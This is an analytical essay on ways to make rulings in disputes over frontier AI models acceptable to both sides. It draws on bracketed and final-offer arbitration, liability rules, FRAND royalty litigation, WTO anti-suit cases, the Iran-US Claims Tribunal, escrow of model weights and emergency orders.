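The announced terms provide for warnings and talks but not for an inspector, an arbitrator or a way to decide who is right. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that the White House announcement doesn't specify when the channel will start, which incidents it covers or what information each side must share. The arrangement resembles the first step of Article XI of the 2025 draft, in which one state asks for an explanation and the other gives one, but it lacks the draft's deadlines.

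Such a channel could still let Washington warn Beijing if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, before Beijing decided that it was under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. He expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

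In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared methods could later help them agree on facts, though Bessent did not describe any joint testing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The dispute over chip exports remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It isn't clear whether the dialogue's planned November round took place.

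The two governments also disagree about international rules. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times before the meeting, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A treaty with a binding tribunal would be even less likely.

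## How a ruling could be made acceptable

A party that refuses an all-or-nothing ruling may accept one that takes less from the loser. It may also want proof that the other side will pay, or an order that protects the asset during the case. Researchers have proposed only a few such arrangements for AI. Most of the other arrangements come from wage talks, patent disputes and the settlement of the Iranian hostage crisis.

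### Brackets

In bracketed arbitration, also called high-low arbitration, the parties agree on a minimum and a maximum award before the tribunal rules. If the tribunal's award falls outside these limits, the nearer limit applies. American lawyers often use brackets in injury claims. The JAMS Comprehensive Rules, which Anthropic's commercial terms name, allow brackets if both parties agree in writing. JAMS then doesn't tell the arbitrator the limits unless the parties want it to. Nobody appears to have proposed brackets specifically for disputes over AI models.

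Suppose Alder and Birch have equal chances of winning an asset worth 100, and each party's utility is again the square root of what it receives. An all-or-nothing ruling is worth as much to each as a certain 25. If a bracket gives the winner 70 and the loser 30, their utilities are about 8.4 and 5.5. The average utility is 6.9, which a certain 48 would also give. The average payout is 50 in both cases, so the bracket almost doubles the value of the ruling by reducing the risk.

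Brackets appeal less to a party that is confident of winning. With these numbers, a party that puts its chance of winning above 77 per cent would prefer an unlimited ruling. If both sides put their chances at 80 per cent, each values the bracketed ruling at 61 and the unlimited one at 64.

A party in possession may also need a more generous bracket. In the earlier example, Birch had a 70 per cent chance of winning, but it could keep using the model without a ruling, which was worth 60 to it. Birch would refuse a 70/30 bracket because that is worth only 56 to it. If Birch instead got 80 for winning and 40 for losing, the ruling would be worth about 67 to it. Alder would then get 20 for losing and 60 for winning. It should value this at about 30, compared with 9 for an all-or-nothing ruling, so Alder should accept this bracket even though it favours Birch.

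The parties still have to agree on the bracket's limits, which can be almost as hard as settling the case. Brackets also work only if the tribunal can divide what is in dispute. For example, there is no midpoint both sides would recognize on whether the Department of War may use Claude for a particular kind of surveillance.

### Final offers

In final-offer arbitration, each side submits an offer and the tribunal must choose one of them. Suppose a tribunal thinks Birch should pay Alder a royalty of $40 million a year. Alder asks for $70 million and Birch offers $25 million. Birch's offer is closer, so Alder gets $25 million. If Alder had asked for $50 million, it would have got $50 million. In conventional arbitration, where the tribunal can choose any figure, Alder would have risked much less by exaggerating.

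Evidence from New Jersey supports this reasoning. The state used final-offer arbitration by default for pay disputes between local governments and police and fire officers' unions until 1996, when it switched to conventional arbitration. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang modelled how the parties choose their offers, fitted the model to cases from 1978 to 1995, and simulated how later cases would have gone under the old system. Under conventional arbitration, the expected gap between the two offers was more than twice as large, and the information the offers gave the arbitrator about the right wage was less than half as precise.

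Conventional arbitration still produced awards closer to the ideal wage, as New Jersey law defined it, even though the arbitrator knew less. The freedom to choose a figure between the offers mattered more than the lost information. These disputes were about percentage pay rises, and arbitrators could look at what similar workers earned. If arbitrators know much less about the value of a frontier model, better information from the parties could matter more than it did in New Jersey.

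Kong and colleagues also found that the unions were more cautious than the employers. Cautious parties make moderate offers, which arbitrators choose more often, so caution raised the average pay award. But the unions were still worse off than if they hadn't minded the risk. A start-up in a final-offer case against a large technology company would probably be in the same position.

Final offers may also encourage settlement. American baseball uses final-offer arbitration in pay disputes, and The Sports Economist's *Does Baseball’s Salary Arbitration Process Reduce Player Performance and Weaken Player-Club Relationships?* describes 1,400 negotiations that reached an exchange of salary demands. Of these, 83 per cent settled before the hearing. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* shows that a dislike of risk on at least one side can explain the settlements. The high rate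 doesn't prove that the format causes settlements, because most ordinary lawsuits also settle.

Overconfidence weakens the effect. *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* argues that optimistic parties make offers that are further apart, so each takes a bigger risk than it realizes.

In 2021 Australia made final-offer arbitration the default for disputes between news publishers and platforms such as Google and Facebook. By 2024 no dispute had reached an arbitrator, because the platforms had signed deals with publishers instead. The same format could work for disputes over the price of a model licence or of computing power. It would work badly if Alder demanded that Birch delete the model and Birch offered nothing, since the tribunal would have to choose one of those two outcomes.

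### Money or access instead of ownership

A tribunal can also decide who has the right to a model without letting that party stop others from using it. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or infringe the right if they pay a price that a court sets. A tribunal could give the right to either Alder or Birch and protect it with either rule, which makes four possible rulings.

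| | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alder has the right | Birch must stop using the model unless Alder agrees to a price | Birch may continue, but pays a royalty the tribunal sets |
| Birch has the right | Birch may continue, and Alder can stop it only by buying it out | Alder can make Birch stop, but pays compensation the tribunal sets |

US patent law moved towards liability rules in 2006, when the Supreme Court decided *eBay v. MercExchange*. The Court held that a patent owner who wins a case isn't automatically entitled to an order that stops the infringement. The owner must show, among other things, that money wouldn't be enough to make up for the harm.

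A liability rule limits what Birch can lose. Suppose the model earns Birch $200 million a year, and a replacement would take a year to build. If Alder could shut the model down, it could demand most of the $200 million, even if a fair royalty was only $60 million. If the tribunal instead sets the royalty at $60 million, Birch keeps $140 million and its customers can go on using the model.

Alder may care more about access than money, particularly if it develops models itself. The tribunal could then give Alder a copy of the weights and the right to run them, and leave Birch with its own copy. If Alder has no machines to run the model on, the award could include 3,000 of the 10,000 chips that Birch rents from Cedar. A share of chips is easier to check than a share of profits, because Cedar records who uses the chips and for how long. But Cedar would have to agree, and if the chips are American,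 Alder might need permission from the US government.

OpenAI and SpaceX reached a similar result without a tribunal when they settled their dispute over Cursor.

The most prominent proposals for liability rules in AI concern training data rather than ownership of models. In December 2025, a committee of India's trade department proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works without permission if they pay a royalty.

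A liability rule fails if the right holder objects to the use itself. Anthropic, for example, would not have accepted a higher fee for letting Claude run autonomous weapons. The rule also depends on a reasonable price. If the tribunal sets the royalty far too low, Alder loses almost as much as if it had lost the case.

### Sharing the gains in advance

Parties can also limit the loss before any dispute begins by promising each other or the public a share of future gains. The best-known such proposal for AI is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. A developer that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if AI made the company extraordinarily rich.

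The proposal measures a company's profits as a share of world economic output. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on profits above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion. Signing costs very little now, because no company's profits are close to $2.4 trillion.

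The money would go to humanity in general, so the clause alone gives Birch little reason to accept a ruling for Alder. Competitors could adapt it by each owning part of the other. If Alder and Birch each held 30 per cent of the other's shares and the winner of a dispute gained 100, the loser would gain 30 through its shares. This has the same effect as the 70/30 bracket, and they could arrange it before they knew what they would dispute.

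Because Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, it would recover some of what it lost if OpenAI earned more by selling through other cloud providers. This may have made it easier for Microsoft to give up its exclusive licence.

Competition authorities might object to direct rivals holding stakes in each other, since companies that share profits have less reason to compete. A company could also use its best model internally and report little profit from it. The greatest weakness is that the promise to share profits becomes expensive only once the company is extremely powerful, which is when a court would find it hardest to enforce. Between states, sharing money would not reassure a government that fears the other's army.

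### How courts set a fair royalty

Patents that are essential to technical standards show how liability rules work in practice. A standard such as 5G lets phones from different makers communicate, and a company that owns a patent on technology the standard requires could demand almost any price from those makers. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. An owner who makes this promise gives up the right to exclude others, and the main dispute is usually about the price.

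No international body has the authority to set that price, so national courts do it. In *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* (2020), Huawei argued that an English court should set a royalty only for British patents. The UK Supreme Court upheld a worldwide rate, as Conflict of Laws' *Unwired Planet v Huawei [2020] UKSC 37* (2020) explains. If Huawei refused to pay it, the court would stop Huawei from selling the infringing products in the UK. The court had direct power only over the British market, but the threat of losing sales there pressed Huawei to accept a worldwide licence.

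Courts mostly use two methods to set royalties for patents in a standard. They can find a comparable licence and adjust it, much as an estate agent values a house from recent sales nearby. Or they can estimate the total royalty for all the patents in the standard and give each owner its share.

In 2026, courts in three countries applied these methods to the same dispute over what Samsung should pay the Chinese company ZTE. Their previous licence had expired at the end of 2023. Samsung sued in London on 19 December 2024 and ZTE sued in Chongqing four days later, according to Mondaq's *중국 충칭 제1중급인민법원, ZTE와 삼성전자 글로벌 특허 라이선스 분쟁 관련 판결 선고*, a Korean-language summary. The table shows the results reported in WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026).

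| Court | Main method | What Samsung should pay |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, London | ZTE's 2020 licence with Apple, adjusted upwards | $392 million |
| Regional Court, Munich | Top-down | Up to $798 million would be fair; the court's own estimate was $640 million |
| Intermediate Court, Chongqing | Comparable licences and top-down | $717–787 million would be fair, so it approved ZTE's offer of $731 million |

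The Munich court assumed that all the patents together should cost 8 per cent of an average phone price of $170, or $13.60. ZTE's share of the patents was 5.7 per cent, which comes to about 77 cents a phone. The court then took off 30 per cent because Samsung sells so many phones and added 10 per cent because it thought Samsung had negotiated badly. WilmerHale notes that the court cited no evidence for the 8 per cent.

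The Chongqing figure is almost twice the London one. Some of the difference comes from how the judges read the old contracts. The London judge decided that Samsung owed nothing for 2024 and that the expired licence already covered some of ZTE's patents, while the Munich judges thought it did not. The Munich court also never saw that licence or the one with Apple, because in German cases the claimant largely controls which documents the court receives.

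These results suggest that courts could struggle to price AI models consistently. Judges have valued phone patents for years and can look at other companies' licences, but they still came up with very different prices. There are far fewer licences for frontier weights, and most are secret. Still, Samsung could go on selling phones even if it paid the highest figure, and ZTE would receive hundreds of millions even at the lowest, so neither company had to fear the kind of loss that makes a winner-takes-all ruling unacceptable.

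### A licence now and the price later

A patent owner and a user can also let arbitrators set the price. Nokia owns patents on video technology that the computer makers Acer and ASUS need. It sued them in Germany, the US, Brazil, India and Europe's Unified Patent Court, and they asked an English court to set a worldwide royalty. Nokia then offered them an immediate worldwide licence, under which arbitrators would set the final terms following the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC).

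On 12 May 2026 England's Court of Appeal ruled for Nokia in *Acer v Nokia* (2026) and suspended the English case. According to Mondaq's *Acer & ASUS v Nokia*, the court reasoned that if several sets of terms are fair, the patent owner may choose among them, and that the choice of forum is one of those terms. The court also considered it important that the licence would start at once and protect Acer and ASUS from being shut out of any market during the arbitration.

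Acer and ASUS objected that arbitration requires consent, and that this ruling in effect forced them into it. The objection has some merit, since they could refuse Nokia's offer only by giving up the protection of a licence. But the court applied its principle to both sides, holding six days later that Nokia couldn't make Acer and ASUS put their own patents into the arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's *Come Together?* adds that the court left open whether an offer to arbitrate would be enough without an immediate licence.

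Amazon and the patent company InterDigital chose arbitration themselves after a long dispute between courts. The Unified Patent Court's division in Mannheim ordered Amazon not to pursue parts of its English case, then found that Amazon had broken the order by making certain statements to the English judge. The English judge criticized the Mannheim court for creating an unnecessary conflict. The conflict made litigation less attractive to both companies, and in June 2026 they agreed to end all their lawsuits and let arbitrators set the final terms.

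Mondaq's *A FRANDly Forum?* points out that private arbitration awards fit poorly with a promise not to discriminate, because other users can't see what their competitors pay. The Court of Appeal thought arbitrators could publish their awards with the secret parts removed.

Alder and Birch could use Nokia's structure. Alder would license the disputed model to Birch on the first day, Birch would pay a provisional royalty, and a tribunal would set the final price later. Birch would not have to fear losing its product, and a slow tribunal would do less harm. But patent owners accept this system because they promised to license their patents in return for a place in the standard. No frontier developer is known to have made such a promise about its weights, and the terms that many customers agree to forbid training another model, which is the use a competitor would want most.

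### The EU, China and the power to set a worldwide price

If one court can set a price for the whole world, each side will try to get its own court to do it first. In August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court approved anti-suit orders against patent owners and fines of 1 million yuan a day for disobeying them, as China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025) recounts. A phone maker could then ask a Chinese court to set the royalty and forbid the patent owner from suing anywhere else.

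The EU brought case DS611 at the World Trade Organization. In July 2023, the two sides agreed that arbitrators would hear any appeal. The panel was still working, so neither side knew which of them would need to appeal. In February 2025, the panel gave them its report, which rejected most of the EU's claims, and the EU appealed.

The appeal arbitrators ruled for the EU on the central point on 21 July 2025. Their award, the WTO's *China* (2025), interprets TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, to mean that a member must protect patents at home and avoid frustrating the protection that other members give. They reasoned that a phone maker normally has a reason to take a licence because the patent owner can otherwise sue it, and that an anti-suit order removes that risk in every country at once. The owner then has to negotiate from a weaker position and can't meaningfully use its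 right to agree on a licence.

China then told the organization that it had withdrawn the policy through a court notice of 23 September 2025, according to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026). *China’s ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), a post on China IPR, a blog about Chinese patent law, identifies no new Chinese anti-suit orders over essential patents since the award. But it reports that ordinary searches of the court's website in April 2026 did not turn up the notice, and that Chinese courts were still publishing material that praised the earlier orders.

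This is a rare case of a great power losing a binding decision and changing course, at least formally. The dispute was well suited to arbitration because China lost a bargaining advantage for its phone makers rather than a military capability, and had promised to accept the result before knowing what it would be. The arbitrators took exactly 90 days, but by then the EU had waited two and a half years since the panel's creation, which would be very long in a dispute over a frontier model.

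South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China’s standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticizes the award as a threat to national autonomy. The arbitrators' principle is broad, because many court decisions affect bargaining over foreign patents. European courts have also issued orders to protect their own cases from foreign ones, as in the conflict between the Mannheim and London courts. The award concerns intellectual property, so it doesn't settle whether the Dutch court could order Wingtech to withdraw its claims over control of Nexperia.

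In a second case, DS632, the EU challenges the power of Chinese courts to set worldwide royalties without both parties' consent. The EU's main example is a 2023 Chongqing decision that set terms for Nokia's patents over the company's objections. China blocked the EU's first request for a panel in February 2026. EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports that China argued at that meeting that the subject is too complex for the organization and that no international solution exists. The panel was created on 19 March and the case was still pending in October, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026).

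The EU's position is awkward. Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* argues that German judges achieve much the same result as Chinese ones when they ban a company's products unless it takes a worldwide licence. It also asks why a patent owner's promise of a fair licence to everyone doesn't count as consent. The EU could answer that Nokia promised a fair price but never agreed to accept the Chongqing court's estimate of it. But by that reasoning, English courts also lack consent when they set worldwide rates.

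The same problem would arise if national courts began to set royalties for AI models. Alder would sue in London and Birch in Singapore, and each would ask for a worldwide price. They could avoid this by agreeing on one tribunal before the dispute, and the Acer ruling suggests that English courts would respect that agreement.

### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

Limits on the loss don't help if the winner can't collect. The United States and Iran faced this problem in 1981, when neither trusted the other to obey a ruling. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian state assets. American companies then sued Iran in US courts over contracts it had cancelled or property it had taken.

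The two governments reached a settlement through Algeria in January 1981. Iran freed the 52 remaining hostages, and the United States ended the lawsuits and began to release the assets. Both accepted a tribunal in The Hague that would hear the companies' claims and some claims between the governments.

Part of the released money went into a security account in the Netherlands, which held $1 billion to pay Americans who won their claims. If the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to refill the account. An American company with an award therefore didn't need to find Iranian property or persuade a court to seize it. Iran accepted this because the rest of its money would otherwise have stayed frozen.

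Neither side could control the tribunal or prevent it from sitting. Each government appointed three of the nine arbitrators, and those six chose the other three. If the six couldn't agree, an outside authority chose. Most cases went to a chamber of three, with one arbitrator from each group.

The arrangement survived serious conflicts. In 1984 two Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague, and the tribunal stopped work until Iran replaced them. In the 1990s Iran let the account fall below the minimum, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its obligation. Even so, the tribunal dealt with more than 3,900 cases, and American claimants received more than $2 billion. In 1990 the governments settled the smallest claims as a group for $105 million.

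Only American claimants had this security, so Iran had to enforce its own awards against American companies in national courts. In 1992 a US appeals court refused to enforce one against Avco, an aircraft engine maker, because the tribunal had misled Avco about what evidence it needed to provide. The tribunal later held the US government liable for the unpaid award. Claims between the two governments took much longer, and some were still open forty years after the tribunal began.

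Nobody appears to have proposed such a tribunal for AI, but the dispute over Nexperia meets some of the conditions for one, because the Chinese and Dutch courts have each restricted one side's property. The companies could ask both courts to release part of that property into a neutral account that would pay whichever side won an arbitration. Each company would give up some leverage for a better chance of being paid.

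The model fits a dispute between the United States and China over frontier AI much less well. The Hague tribunal mostly decided who owed money for past events. If China accused the United States of hiding a data centre, it would want the training there stopped, and no deposit could replace a military lead. The United States also held $12 billion of Iran's money when it negotiated. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other hold that much of its property as security.

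### Deposits and escrow

Companies can create their own security accounts. Indian courts order patent users to deposit money while a case continues, and WilmerHale reports that the Delhi High Court reaffirmed this practice in a case against the phone maker Xiaomi. English judges have instead set provisional royalties around the midpoint between the two sides' figures. This rewards exaggeration, because every $20 million Alder adds to its demand raises the midpoint by $10 million.

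A deposit can also discourage cheating. Suppose Birch could gain 40 by secretly keeping a copy of the model after a ruling against it, and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. To deter it, the deposit it would forfeit must be at least 80, almost as much as the model is worth. A large company could offer a bank guarantee for that amount, but a start-up probably couldn't. Better detection reduces the deposit needed. If the chance of being caught rose to 80 per cent, a deposit of 50 would be enough.

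In escrow, a neutral custodian holds something until an agreed event. Software customers have long used it to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt, and some escrow companies now offer to hold AI models too. Alder and Birch could use it for the weights. Birch would compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, so that Alder could later confirm that the file is the right one. The custodian would store an encrypted copy, and the key would be split into three parts, for Alder, Birch and the tribunal. Any two parts would open the file, so neither company could open it alone, but if one refused to obey the award, the other could open it with the tribunal's help.

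Escrow ensures that Alder will receive the model if it wins, even if Birch deletes its own copy or goes bankrupt. It can't show that Birch isn't secretly using another copy. Guarding against that would require Birch to run the model only on machines that the custodian controls, and this would still miss any copy Birch made before the dispute. Escrow also gives thieves another copy to target.

### Emergency orders and limits on use

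An order has to come quickly if the asset is easy to copy. An emergency arbitrator decides urgent requests before the full tribunal exists. Under the ICC's rules, the arbitrator should decide within 15 days of receiving the file. Since January 2025, the Singapore International Arbitration Centre's rules have let emergency arbitrators issue a short-term protective order before the other side learns of the request, and then hear both sides.

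Amazon's dispute with India's Future group shows how much such an order can leave unprotected. Amazon had invested in a Future company, and in October 2020 a Singapore emergency arbitrator told the group not to sell its shops to Reliance, a competitor. India's Supreme Court ruled in August 2021 that the order was enforceable. In early 2022 Reliance took over hundreds of the shops anyway. It had already acquired many of the leases, and Future had fallen behind on the rent. Amazon lost most of what the order was supposed to preserve. Cedar could do something similar to Alder by giving Birch's chips to another customer.

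Speed matters even more if the possessor's lead is growing. In the earlier example of a growing lead, an order that slowed Birch to Alder's pace would hold the lead at about 13 per cent if it came after two weeks, and at about 45 per cent if it came after six months. An award after six months would come too late for Alder, though it might count as quick in most business disputes.

A complete ban could ruin Birch before the case is decided. Wingtech's experience with Nexperia illustrates this danger. The order can instead let Birch keep serving its existing customers but forbid it to use the model to train or improve other models. Birch then keeps its income, and Alder is protected against Birch's growing lead. Alder should also deposit money to compensate Birch if Birch wins, because otherwise Alder might ask for a freeze just to slow down a competitor.

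A limit on computing power is easier to check than a limit on research, which Birch might break unnoticed because answering a customer and helping an engineer look much the same from outside. If Birch needs 2,000 chips for its customers, the order could restrict it to 2,000 and have Cedar report Birch's use each week. Cedar would have to promise this in its own contract, since an arbitrator normally can't give it orders. Birch could still rent chips elsewhere under another name, but training a frontier model takes so many that this would be expensive and risky.

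The other possible interim order gives Alder access too. If both companies can use the disputed model during the case, neither gains a lead from it, and the tribunal has less reason to hurry. But if Alder then loses, it can't unlearn what it discovered, so it would have to pay for the access. This works for two companies that mainly want to make money. Two governments could in principle make the same bargain, but each would have to give the other a capability that could later be used against it.
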